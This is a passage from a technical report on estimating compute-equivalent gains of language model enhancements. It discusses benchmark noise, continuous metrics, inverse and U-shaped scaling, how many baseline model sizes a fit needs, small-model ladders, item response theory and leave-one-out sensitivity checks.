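An average over checkpoints describes the training recipe near the end of the run rather than the released model. This suits a baseline curve, which is meant to describe a recipe. But if scores are still rising quickly, the average will be lower than the final model's true score.

Heineman and colleagues also tried keeping only the subtasks of a benchmark with the highest signal-to-noise ratios, where signal is the spread of scores among models trained with similar compute. Sixteen subtasks of MMLU had a higher ratio than the whole test, and small models' rankings on them correctly predicted the ranking of larger models 2.6 percentage points more often. Some of the rejected subtasks were probably faulty. Half of the 20 subtasks with errors in at least 5% of their questions were among the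 20 with the lowest ratios.

This remedy is riskier when estimating a compute-equivalent gain. The shorter test covers fewer subjects, so the gain applies to a narrower set of abilities. It also has more data noise, which Heineman and colleagues' measure can't detect because every checkpoint answers the same questions. Their signal is how widely scores differ between models with the same compute, but estimating a compute-equivalent gain requires scores that rise steeply with compute relative to their noise.

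Dropping noisy models can also bias the fit. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their power law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores varied more. Near the cutoff, this rule keeps lucky runs and drops unlucky ones, which makes the lower end of the curve too high and the slope too shallow. A cutoff based on compute avoids this bias.

### Replacing accuracy with a smoother measure

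The largest reductions in noise come from replacing right-or-wrong marking with a continuous measure. Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. This measure can show progress even when a model never solves a problem, because the probability it assigns to the correct solution can still rise. The table compares bits per byte with the usual score. The prediction errors are from using models with up to 1 billion parameters to predict the results of a 13-billion-parameter model.

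| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio: usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio: bits per byte | Prediction error: usual score | Prediction error: bits per byte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 7.6% | 27.8% |

Prediction error fell on 73% of the benchmarks but rose sharply on SQuAD. The percentages for the two measures are not directly comparable, because each is relative to its own scale. A 1% error in bits per byte corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 in compute if bits per byte fall by 10% with each tenfold increase in compute, but to a factor of 10 if they fall by only 1%.

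Bits per byte also measure the probability the model assigns to a given answer, rather than whether it can produce one. Many enhancements change how the model arrives at its answer. A calculator, a verifier or a majority vote does not change the probability of a fixed text, so its gain on this measure would be 1 however many more problems the model solved with it. Fine-tuning does change the probabilities, but partly by teaching the model the style of the reference answers. The measure is therefore best suited to comparing pretraining recipes.

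In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (May 2026), Patel, Reddy and colleagues use more of the information in a written solution. They run an expert's solution through a model and record statistics at each token, such as how highly the model ranked the expert's token and how uncertain the model was. Combining ten statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxy metrics, without the model generating any text.

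The proxies were tested on 18 reasoning models and six difficult benchmarks, including GPQA. A combination of proxies was fitted on four benchmarks at a time and used to rank the models on the other two. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the actual rankings, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss on web text. Within training runs, proxies also predicted later accuracy over an 18-fold range of compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods.

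Like bits per byte, these proxies can't measure the benefit of a tool or of longer thinking, because the model only reads a finished solution. They could still improve the baseline curve by predicting the unenhanced models' accuracy. The enhanced model's measured accuracy would then be compared with that curve, so both scores would be on the same scale. Calculating a gain would also require a curve from compute to proxy, making this another two-stage fit.

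## What if larger models score no better, or worse?

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the score on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems with five answer options, but Davidson and colleagues calculated a compute-equivalent gain of only 0.05 for it. Taken literally, that would mean prompting did as much harm as cutting pretraining compute by 95%. The gain came out below 1 because the larger of the two baseline models scored lower than the smaller one, so the line through their scores sloped downwards. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate meaningless.

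### The arithmetic behind 0.05

The scores come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who tested a series of Anthropic models with and without chain-of-thought prompting. Davidson and colleagues' baseline is the line through just two of these models, with 52 and 175 billion parameters. On their assumption of equal training text, compute differs by a factor of 175/52 ≈ 3.4, so the gain for the smaller model is

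3.4^(d/s),

where d is the rise from prompting and s is the change in score from the smaller model to the larger one. A gain of 0.05 requires d/s to be about −2.5, so prompting added about 2.5 times as many points as the larger model lost.

Suppose prompting added 5 points and the larger model scored 2 points lower. The line then rises by 2 points every time the model *shrinks* by a factor of 3.4. To rise by 5 points, it has to go down to about 2.5 billion parameters, which is 0.05 times 52 billion. The next table keeps the 5 points from prompting and varies only the baseline:

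| Change in score from 52 to 175 billion parameters | Calculated gain |
| --- | --- |
| +2 | 21 |
| +1 | 430 |
| +0.5 | 190,000 |
| 0 | no answer |
| −0.5 | 0.000005 |
| −1 | 0.002 |
| −2 | 0.05 |

The estimated gain grows without limit as the baseline flattens, then drops to almost zero once the slope turns negative. A one-point change in the baseline, which is within the random error of many benchmarks, can change the estimated gain from 190,000 to 0.000005.

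A much more sensible conclusion from the same three scores is that 3.4 times more compute did not help as much as prompting, because the 52-billion-parameter model with prompting beat both unenhanced models. By the rule for comparing pairs, the gain is above 3.4. That rule assumes that scores rise with compute, which these scores put in doubt, but prompting beat the extra compute whether or not that assumption is true.

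Lanham and colleagues report that a model with 175 billion parameters scores 28% on AQuA without prompting and 43% with it. Davidson and colleagues infer that the compute-equivalent gain would be even larger at that size. It may well be, but there is no larger unenhanced model to measure it against. The 28% score is only 8 points above guessing, so this model family had barely started to improve on AQuA.

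### Flat, falling and U-shaped curves

Better-documented examples come from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, which drew 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the winning tasks on PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. They put the models' pretraining compute at 0.24, 37, 290 and 2,530 × 10²¹ FLOP.

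Three of the tasks show what can go wrong:

- Pattern Match Suppression asks the model to end a repeating sequence unexpectedly.
- Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, for instance π = 462, and asks a question that depends on it.
- Memo Trap asks for a famous quotation with a different last word.

| Task | Unenhanced scores: 1B, 8B, 62B, 540B | Enhanced model | Enhanced score | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
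| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8, 0.0, 0.0, 0.1 | 8B, one example with written-out reasoning | 87.1 | 10⁸²⁰ |
| Redefine | 71.5, 64.7, 56.7, 44.1 | 540B, one solved example | 69.1 | 0.0006 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6, 33.5, 31.0, 40.2 | 8B, one solved example | 38.3 | 0.32 or 44 |

The gain for Pattern Match Suppression comes from extending a line through the scores of the two largest models. The line rises by only 0.1 points between them, which is one or two correct answers out of 1,428. The other gains come from interpolating between neighbouring models.

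On Redefine, a single example raised the largest model's score by 25 points. But baseline scores fall as models get larger, so the only unenhanced models that score as high are tiny, and the calculation equates the improved model with one trained on about 1/1,800 of the compute. On Memo Trap, baseline scores fall and then rise as models get larger, so a score of 38.3 matches two model sizes.

The formal definition doesn't determine which crossing to use. It uses the least compute that reaches the enhanced score, and the 1-billion-parameter model already exceeds 38.3. Picking answers at random would exceed it too, since each question has two options. The definition also requires that no model reach the base model's score with less compute, and the 8-billion-parameter model fails that requirement. The definition only makes sense for tasks on which more compute helps.

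### Why scores fall, recover or jump

Inverse scaling means that scores fall as models grow. The Redefine task is a clear case, because the largest model did worse than the smallest in every family that McKenzie and colleagues tested. They think that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining, such as the usual meaning of π, and less on the new meaning given in the prompt. They also propose that inverse scaling can occur when models imitate human mistakes in the training data, solve an easier task that resembles the real one, or follow misleading examples in the prompt.

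In U-shaped scaling, scores fall and then recover as models get larger. In the Hindsight Neglect task, the model judges whether someone was right to take a bet with known odds. In all ten solved examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose. The final question breaks this pattern, for example with a bad bet that happened to win. From smallest to largest, the four PaLM models scored 46.7, 20.0, 44.8 and 88.3. Wei and colleagues suggest that the smallest model couldn't do the task at all, the next one learned to judge bets by their outcomes, and the largest worked out the odds. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

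With PaLM included, six of the eleven tasks were U-shaped, four still showed inverse scaling and one improved throughout. A recovery can be partial, as on Memo Trap, where the largest model still scored below the smallest. Scores can also rise and then fall. On Prompt Injection, which tests whether a model ignores instructions hidden in its input, models improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP and then got worse. A rising or falling stretch of a baseline is therefore weak evidence about how larger models would score.

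In a sudden improvement, scores stay flat and then jump, as MMLU scores do when a model learns to answer in the required format. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that when the jump happens depends partly on luck. They reset the final layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model to random values in 80 different ways and trained each copy on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned the format, while others scored 25% or more. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all the copies scored around the guessing rate or better.

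A baseline curve usually has only one model per size, so the size at which scores jump can depend on the random starting values, and chance can even make the curve fall. On an artificial counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer training runs succeeded as models grew, even though the average among successful runs kept rising.

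A sudden jump in scores also distorts the gain. Suppose a family scores 25% up to 10²³ FLOP and 60% at 10²⁴ FLOP. If an enhancement raises the score of a model with 10²¹ FLOP to 30%, the gain is about 140. If it raises the score to 55%, the gain is about 720. The second improvement is six times larger in points, but on a log scale most of either gain comes from the 100-fold increase in compute between 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP, over which the family's score doesn't change.

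### How far a different metric helps

Some jumps in score come from how the benchmark awards points. If an answer has ten tokens and all must be right, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time solves 11% of the questions. At 95% per token, it solves 60%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalizes this with a hidden ability z = a log s + b that rises steadily with scale s. If a question counts as solved only when z exceeds a threshold τ, the score jumps from 0 to 1 at log s = (τ − b)/a, even though z rises smoothly through that point.

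In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues attributed apparent jumps to nonlinear or discontinuous metrics, an argument discussed in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). This explanation seems right for some tasks but not all. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that jumps remain in modular arithmetic and some translation tasks. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), MMLU performance started to improve at a certain pretraining loss, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option or the Brier score, which measures error in the predicted probabilities. Zhao and colleagues also still found two separate groups of MMLU runs when they replaced accuracy with loss.

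Performance can also worsen with model size when it is measured by loss rather than accuracy. On the Prompt Injection task, PaLM's loss rose from 0.3 at the smallest size to 1.7 at the largest. McKenzie and colleagues note that loss can rise simply because a model becomes more confident in its wrong answers.

Continuous metrics help most when the curve is flat because every model is guessing. For that reason, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports bits per byte instead of accuracy for its small models. But these metrics don't capture the benefit of tools and longer reasoning.

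Changing the prompt sometimes works better. When the prompt included one solved example, scaling became flat or U-shaped on all four tasks where PaLM had shown inverse scaling. A researcher studying a verifier could give the same example to both the base and enhanced models, but this isn't possible if the prompt is the enhancement under study. Better prompting also doesn't always help. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines 375 cases in which a larger model that handles images and text did worse than a smaller one. Chain-of-thought prompting reversed 101 of these cases, but the smaller model kept a clear advantage in 96.

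### How common are irregular curves?

The contest selected tasks for bad behaviour, so it can't show how often ordinary benchmarks behave this way. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found regular scaling on only 18, or 39%. They sorted the tasks into six categories:

- predictable: close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss
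- inverse: scores get worse
- nonmonotonic: the trend changes direction
- noisy: scores improve, but with a lot of scatter
- trendless: no clear relationship
- breakthrough: a flat stretch and then a steep rise

The 39% understates how many benchmarks can be used to estimate a compute-equivalent gain, because an S-shaped curve can fit a breakthrough task, and more questions or repeated runs may make a noisy one usable. The 39% also comes from plotting scores against the model's loss on held-out text rather than its compute.

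The same task can scale differently in different studies. Lourie and colleagues compared results from Gadre and colleagues with results from Magnusson and colleagues on ten shared tasks. CommonsenseQA scaled nonmonotonically in the first study and regularly in the second. The two studies used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

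Krajewski and colleagues, by contrast, found regular trends on all twelve benchmarks in their controlled experiments. Several differences help to explain this:

- **Range of compute.** Their 48 training budgets covered a wide range, and leaving out runs near chance cut off the flat beginning of each curve.
- **Tasks.** They chose twelve popular benchmarks. The 46 tasks included some from BIG-Bench, a much more varied collection.
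- **Metric and curve.** They chose a suitable metric for each benchmark and fitted an S-shaped curve. Lourie and colleagues counted only nearly straight lines as predictable, so a smooth S could count as a breakthrough.
- **Training set-up.** Their main fits used a single training recipe, while the 46-task study combined models trained on several text collections.

Poorly tuned small models are another possible cause. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried different training settings, such as learning rates, on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They couldn't reliably fit a curve to the loss with 16 combinations of settings per size, but the fit was accurate with 256.

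The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Scores on a well-chosen benchmark usually rise with model size within a carefully trained family, but most published estimates of compute-equivalent gains use whatever models and tests were available. Even when the average score rises, larger models can do worse on some questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) puts the share of such questions between 3.9% on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and 11.3% on BoolQ, though selecting questions by their results will include some by chance.

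### What to do about them

It is worth checking the answer key before applying any remedy, because a test that marks wrong answers as correct can easily produce inverse scaling. Lourie and colleagues excluded one benchmark, SIQA, because a version of the testing software contained wrong answers.

**Restricting the range** works when there is a good reason to treat part of the curve separately. On Hindsight Neglect, the 8-billion-parameter model is at the bottom of the U-shaped curve. An example with written-out reasoning raised its score from 20.0 to 56.5, which the unenhanced curve reaches between 62 and 540 billion parameters. The compute-equivalent gain is 14. Researchers can choose the range after seeing which answer it gives, so they should fix the rule in advance.

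One option is isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls. Where a larger model scored below a smaller one, it replaces both scores with their average, and it repeats this until no falls remain. For AQuA, this turns the two baseline scores into a flat line below the enhanced score, which leaves only the bound of 3.4. The method is reasonable if the fall is small enough to be due to chance, but it hides a real fall. On Memo Trap, it changes the four scores to 39.7, 39.7, 39.7 and 40.2, so the enhanced score of 38.3 lies below the entire curve.

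**The report should give every value.** "0.32 or 44" accurately describes the result of the Memo Trap calculation and shows readers that they shouldn't rely on either number, though it isn't much use to someone who needs a single estimate. There may be a reason to prefer one crossing, for example if the models near the other are only guessing. Even then, the report should give both values and the reason.

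**Giving only a bound** is usually the best choice. On Memo Trap, the enhanced 8-billion-parameter model beat the unenhanced 62-billion-parameter model but not the 540-billion one, so among the larger models, matching its score took between 7.8 and 68 times as much compute. When scores fall as models get larger, one can say that no larger model tested matched the enhanced score and give the improvement in points. This avoids implying that more compute would have been enough.

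One option is to **drop the benchmark**. Davidson and colleagues suggest correcting or excluding the most misleading estimates. Excluding them is better than averaging in values like 0.05 or 10⁸²⁰, but it can bias the average gain. If larger models don't improve on a benchmark but the enhancement does help, dropping the benchmark makes the average too low, because it removes a case where the enhancement did especially well compared with extra compute. If the enhancement doesn't help either, dropping the benchmark makes the average too high.

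AQuA is a case of the first kind. At 175 billion parameters, chain-of-thought prompting added 15.3 points on AQuA and no more than 4.4 on any of the other seven benchmarks. Leaving AQuA out cuts the average improvement from 3.2 points to 1.5. At 52 billion parameters, the geometric mean of the gains is 1.5 without AQuA, at least 1.6 if AQuA counts as "above 3.4", and 0.97 if it counts as 0.05, which would mean that prompting did nothing on average. The median changes less, from 1.4 without AQuA to about 1.45 with AQuA counted as a high value. A median can include gains that have only a lower bound if they are fewer than half the total and their bounds lie above the middle values.

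There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers are more likely to compare their technique with larger models when the comparison makes the technique look good. Benchmarks on which extra compute helps little may therefore be over-represented. Dropping the flattest ones might partly correct this, but nobody can tell by how much unless the analysis lists the excluded benchmarks and their scores.

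## How many model sizes are enough?

Two model sizes are enough to calculate a slope, but not to check it, because a straight line fits any two scores. You need at least three sizes to see whether a line fits badly, and five or more are much better. Two models that score close to the enhanced score can be more useful than five that score far below it.

### Two models: the LATS estimate

Davidson and colleagues used a slope from two models to calculate a compute-equivalent gain of about 400 for LATS, an agent program that explores a tree of possible steps and reflects on failed attempts. In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran LATS with GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. LATS answered 71% correctly, compared with 32% for ReAct, a simpler program that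 alternates between reasoning and searching.

The slope comes from *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023). When asked the questions directly, GPT-4 scored 37.2% and GPT-3.5 scored 22.4%, a difference of about 15 points.

Both the 15 points and the assumed tenfold difference in compute are uncertain. Chen and colleagues used 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and OpenAI has not published the compute of either model. The table shows how the gain of 400 changes under other assumptions:

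| Difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Compute ratio 5 | Compute ratio 10 | Compute ratio 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 points | 190 | 1,800 | 17,000 |
| 15 points | 66 | 400 | 2,400 |
| 18 points | 33 | 150 | 660 |

The slope also depends on the prompting method. The 15-point difference between the two models is for direct questions, but the 39 points are an improvement over ReAct. With ReAct, Chen and colleagues found a difference of 10.6 points between the models, which raises the gain to 4,800. With chain-of-thought prompting, the difference was 17 points, which lowers the gain to 200. The 71% also comes from a version of LATS that tries chain-of-thought prompting first. LATS built on ReAct alone scored 63%, so the most consistent comparison uses a rise of 31 points and a slope of 10.6, which gives a gain of 840.

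Even that comparison isn't clean. Zhou and colleagues used only 100 questions, and they gave LATS feedback on whether each answer was correct, so it could keep searching after a wrong one. Some of its advantage comes from this feedback, which a larger model answering once would not have.

A lower bound is safer. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored far above the 42% that GPT-4 reached with ReAct, so the compute-equivalent gain is above 10 if the assumed compute ratio is right. Davidson and colleagues give the same bound for agents in their summary table, but they derive it from HumanEval, where GPT-3.5 scored 83.8% with LATS and GPT-4 scored 80.1% without it.

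### Counting parameters against models

Davidson and colleagues' written procedure calls for at least three model sizes, although they made do with two for LATS and for their second estimate of chain-of-thought prompting. A line has two parameters, so the third model is the first that can disagree with it. One spare model is still a poor guide to the size of the errors, so a 95% interval based on the scatter around the curve needs a cutoff well above the usual 1.96:

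| Baseline models | Two-parameter curve: spare models | Cutoff | Sigmoid with free limits: spare models | Cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | none | too few to fit | none |
| 3 | 1 | 12.7 | too few to fit | none |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 | 0 | none |
| 5 | 3 | 3.2 | 1 | 12.7 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2.4 | 4 | 2.8 |

The two-parameter column covers the line, the sigmoid with fixed limits and the power law in log accuracy. A sigmoid with free limits has four parameters, so four models leave it as uncheckable as a line through two. (The cutoffs are only approximate for curves that aren't straight.)

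PaLM's scores on GSM8K rise steeply with model size, but three models are too few to bound the 95% interval for a gain calculated from the fitted line. The line's slope is about 11.9 standard errors from zero. Fitting a line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom, so the slope would have to be 12.7 standard errors from zero for the interval to have finite limits on both sides. Estimating the noise from the number of questions instead gives a narrower interval, but ignores the error from using the wrong curve.

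In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) call five models "a safe bet". They collected data on 485 models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, each predicting a large model's loss from smaller models in its family. In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough to predict the large model's loss to within 10%.

That advice is too optimistic for compute-equivalent gains. Loss is usually smoother than benchmark scores, and each of Choshen and colleagues' models contributed many checkpoints rather than a single score. A small error in loss can also mean a large error in compute. If loss falls by 10% with each tenfold increase in compute, a 4% error in loss, about the best they typically achieved, corresponds to a factor of 2.4 in compute, and a 10% error to a factor of about 10. With one benchmark score per model,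 five sizes are better seen as a minimum for fitting a two-parameter curve.

### Where the models are

For a straight line with a well-determined slope b, the standard error of the logarithm of the equivalent compute is roughly

(σ/b) √(1 + 1/n + (x̂ − x̄)²/S),

where σ is the noise in each score, n the number of baseline models and x̂ the logarithm of the equivalent compute. As before, x̄ is the average log compute of the baseline models and S the sum of their squared distances from it. The last term grows with the distance between the baseline models and the answer.

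Suppose the noise is 2 points, the slope is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the equivalent compute is 10^23.5 FLOP. Two models at 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP give a 95% interval that extends by a factor of 3 in each direction. Five models spread evenly on a log scale from 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP give an interval that extends by a factor of 9.

Using the five distant models also assumes that the same linear trend holds for another two and a half orders of magnitude. If the true slope steepened to 12.5 points per tenfold increase in compute above 10²¹ FLOP, the baseline would reach the enhanced score at 10²³ FLOP, and the fitted line would overestimate the gain by a factor of 3.2. A line through the two nearby models leaves no residuals for estimating the noise, so σ has to come from the number of questions or from repeated runs. These two models also lose their advantage if the enhanced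 score is well outside the range between their scores.

Choshen and colleagues found that models close to the target in size generally gave better predictions, but not reliably. One unusual model could spoil a fit, as the 2.8-billion-parameter model did in the Pythia family. They therefore recommend training more models of different sizes rather than repeatedly training models of the same size.

### When there are too few models

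Epoch AI wanted to calculate gains for more reasoning models but didn't have enough data points to fit a good curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok. It had no compute estimates for Gemini, so it couldn't plot scores against compute. The Llama family had no clear reasoning model to compare with its base models.

More model sizes would not have solved every problem. DeepSeek trained its base model V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of its reasoning model R1. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of reasoning training, and a gain calculated by comparing V3 with R1 would leave that part out.

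### Ladders of small models

A developer can create the missing points by training a ladder, a series of small models with the same recipe as the large one. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a ladder with four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained for four durations, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Training the 16 models took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for the two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose scores they were meant to predict.

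They first predicted a task loss, the bits per byte of the correct answer, from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

A sigmoid then converted this loss to accuracy. Over eight benchmarks, the average prediction error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On a baseline with a slope of 10, an error of 4 points corresponds to a factor of 2.5 in compute. Predicting accuracy directly from N and D gave average errors above 30 points.

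Krajewski and colleagues later got better results from a direct fit than from a two-stage one. But their held-out models used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the models in the fit, whereas the target models here used about 80 and 200 times as much as the largest ladder model. They also used a different curve and left out runs near chance.

The formula with separate N and D is especially useful for compute-equivalent gains. As Bhagia and colleagues point out, a FLOP count can't distinguish a compute-optimal model from one trained on far more text than is optimal. With the fitted formula, one can instead calculate the least compute that reaches the loss ℓ corresponding to the enhanced model's accuracy. Minimising 6ND at a fixed loss gives

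N = [A(1 + α/β)/(ℓ − E)]^(1/α) and D = [B(1 + β/α)/(ℓ − E)]^(1/β).

The equivalent compute is then C′ = 6ND, and it describes a compute-optimal model, as the formal definition requires.

Whether parameter counts include embeddings, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, matters more on a ladder than elsewhere. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law methods, includes this in its checklist of details for researchers to report. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one embedding table would add about 40% to the parameter count of Bhagia and colleagues' smallest model but only 4% to that of the 13-billion-parameter model. Counting it changes the calculated compute ratio between the two models by about a third.

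Later work extends ladders to harder benchmarks, on which small models score near zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the models varying amounts of hints, fits accuracy as a function of compute and hint amount, and sets the hint amount to zero to predict ordinary scores. On a ladder called Delphi, a fit to models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP predicted the accuracy of a 10²³ FLOP model to within 3 points. A curve fitted to the same models without hints overestimated it.

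Outsiders can't train a ladder of model sizes for GPT or Claude because they don't know the training recipe, but they can use open suites that other researchers have already trained. One of the largest, DataDecide, has 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained on 25 data mixtures. Those are plenty of sizes to fit a curve, but the largest model is too small to compare directly with most enhanced models of practical interest.

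*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curve with a neural network trained on checkpoints of many open models. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves, and it worked on model families outside its training data. Estimating a compute-equivalent gain would still require finding the compute at which the predicted accuracy equals the enhanced score, and a prediction far beyond the training examples would be hard to check.

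### Checkpoints from a single run

One training run can supply hundreds of checkpoints, each with a score at a different amount of compute, but most of them are unfinished models. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, usually falls towards the end of a run, and this improves the model. A checkpoint taken before the rate has fallen therefore scores lower than a model whose learning-rate schedule was planned for that amount of compute. An early checkpoint is also too large for the amount of text it has been trained on.

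Suppose a finished model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 50, and another trained with 10²² FLOP scores 40. A checkpoint from the larger run at 10²² FLOP scores only 37, so a line through the checkpoint and the final model rises 13 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 10. If an enhancement raises the larger model's score to 60, the true gain is 10×, but this line gives 5.9×. If another enhancement raises the smaller finished model's score to 45, the true gain is 3.2×, but the line gives 4.1×. Using the unfinished checkpoint underestimates gains when the enhanced score is above the larger model's original score and overestimates them when it is below.

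Choshen and colleagues nevertheless found that including checkpoints greatly improved predictions of loss, as long as they dropped the earliest ones. For some families, such as OPT and Pythia, ignoring checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens reduced errors from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. They didn't correct for the learning rate. A small bias may be acceptable when predicting loss, but it can matter when estimating a compute-equivalent gain, which depends on the slope.

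Bhagia and colleagues used checkpoints more selectively, predicting loss from only the final checkpoints of the 16 runs but relating loss to accuracy with about 1,400 intermediate and final checkpoints. This makes sense because an unfinished model has both higher loss and lower accuracy, so it can still lie on the same loss-accuracy curve. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also treats checkpoints as a source of loss-accuracy pairs that takes little extra compute. Still, 1,400 checkpoints from 16 runs contain much less information than 1,400 separate models, so an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

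Another option is to finish a checkpoint by lowering the learning rate over a short final stretch of training. The 7-billion-parameter target was scheduled to train on 5 trillion tokens, but training stopped at 3.9 trillion. The researchers then lowered the learning rate over another 50 billion tokens, which added about 1.3% to the compute. Doing this at several points in one run would give several finished models of the same size for little extra compute.

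### Sharing information between models

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, estimates each test taker's ability separately from the difficulty of each question. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, apply it to model families. The chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−d(θ − z))),

where z is the question's difficulty and d measures how sharply it separates weak from strong models. Ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, θ = a log₁₀ C + b. If the base model is on that line, an enhancement that raises its ability from θ to θ* has a gain of

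10^((θ* − θ)/a).

Only a and b are specific to the model family. The questions' parameters come from other models, so a few model sizes can be enough to fit an S-shaped curve that would otherwise need many more.

Truong and colleagues tested whether the method could predict which data mixtures would produce the best 1-billion-parameter models, using 6,612 checkpoints from DataDecide and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They estimated the questions' parameters from five of the mixtures, then used 50 questions per benchmark, about one in 75 overall, to measure models trained on the other 20. The method matched the best conventional approach on three benchmarks and beat it on four. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande it found no useful trend, because the questions were too similar in difficulty to separate the models.

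The method reduces the number of questions needed more than the number of model sizes. Two sizes still aren't enough to tell whether a family's ability rises in a straight line. The most accurate version uses the probability a model assigns to the correct option, so it would miss the benefit of a calculator or a majority vote, just as bits per byte would. A version that uses right-or-wrong answers avoids this problem, but an enhancement may change which questions are hard. For example, a calculator helps with arithmetic but not reading, and a single ability score can't represent that difference.

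### Leaving out one model at a time

Anyone with at least three baseline models can check how much the gain depends on each of them:

1. Remove one baseline model.
2. Fit the same kind of curve to the rest.
3. Recalculate the gain, keeping the enhanced score and the base model's actual compute unchanged.
4. Put the model back and repeat with the next one.
5. Give the full range of gains beside the main estimate.

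The table does this for two of the Minerva estimates:

| PaLM models in the fit | GSM8K, Minerva 62B: line | GSM8K, Minerva 62B: power law in log accuracy | MATH, Minerva 8B: line | MATH, Minerva 8B: power law in log accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 5.7 | 5.4 | 1,400 | 300 |
| Without 8B | 5.9 | 5.8 | 840 | 400 |
| Without 62B | 6.3 | 6.4 | 1,300 | 320 |
| Without 540B | 3.8 | 2.7 | 5,400 | 160 |

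On GSM8K, removing either of the smaller models hardly changes the estimate. Removing the largest changes it more, because the enhanced score then lies above every remaining baseline score and the curve has to be extrapolated. On MATH, the line's estimates range from 840 to 5,400, a factor of 6.5, and the power law's range from 160 to 400, a factor of 2.4. These ranges don't overlap, so a narrow range is no evidence that the curve has the right shape, and the check has to be repeated with at least one other curve.

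The check also doesn't identify which model is unusual. Choshen and colleagues found that cross-validation, which also leaves models out in turn, failed to detect the ones that spoiled their fits. The check is impossible for LATS, because removing either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 leaves only one score, which isn't enough to estimate a slope.

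## How much does the result depend on the model family?

Davidson and colleagues calculated that chain-of-thought prompting has a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 on math word problems with Google's PaLM models, and above 67 on one other task. With Anthropic's models, they calculated a gain of only 1.2 to 2 on seven datasets. The model family may be one reason for the difference, but the tasks and the method of calculation also changed.

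### One technique in two families

| Family | Task | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM | GSM8K and MAWPS (math word problems) | about 9 |
| PaLM | Sports (judging whether a statement about sport is plausible) | about 9 |
| PaLM | Letter Concat (joining the last letters of several words) | above 67 |
| Anthropic | HellaSwag | 2 |
| Anthropic | OpenBookQA | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | ARC-Challenge | 1.5 |
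| Anthropic | TruthfulQA and ARC-Easy | 1.4 |
| Anthropic | LogiQA | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | MMLU | 1.2 |

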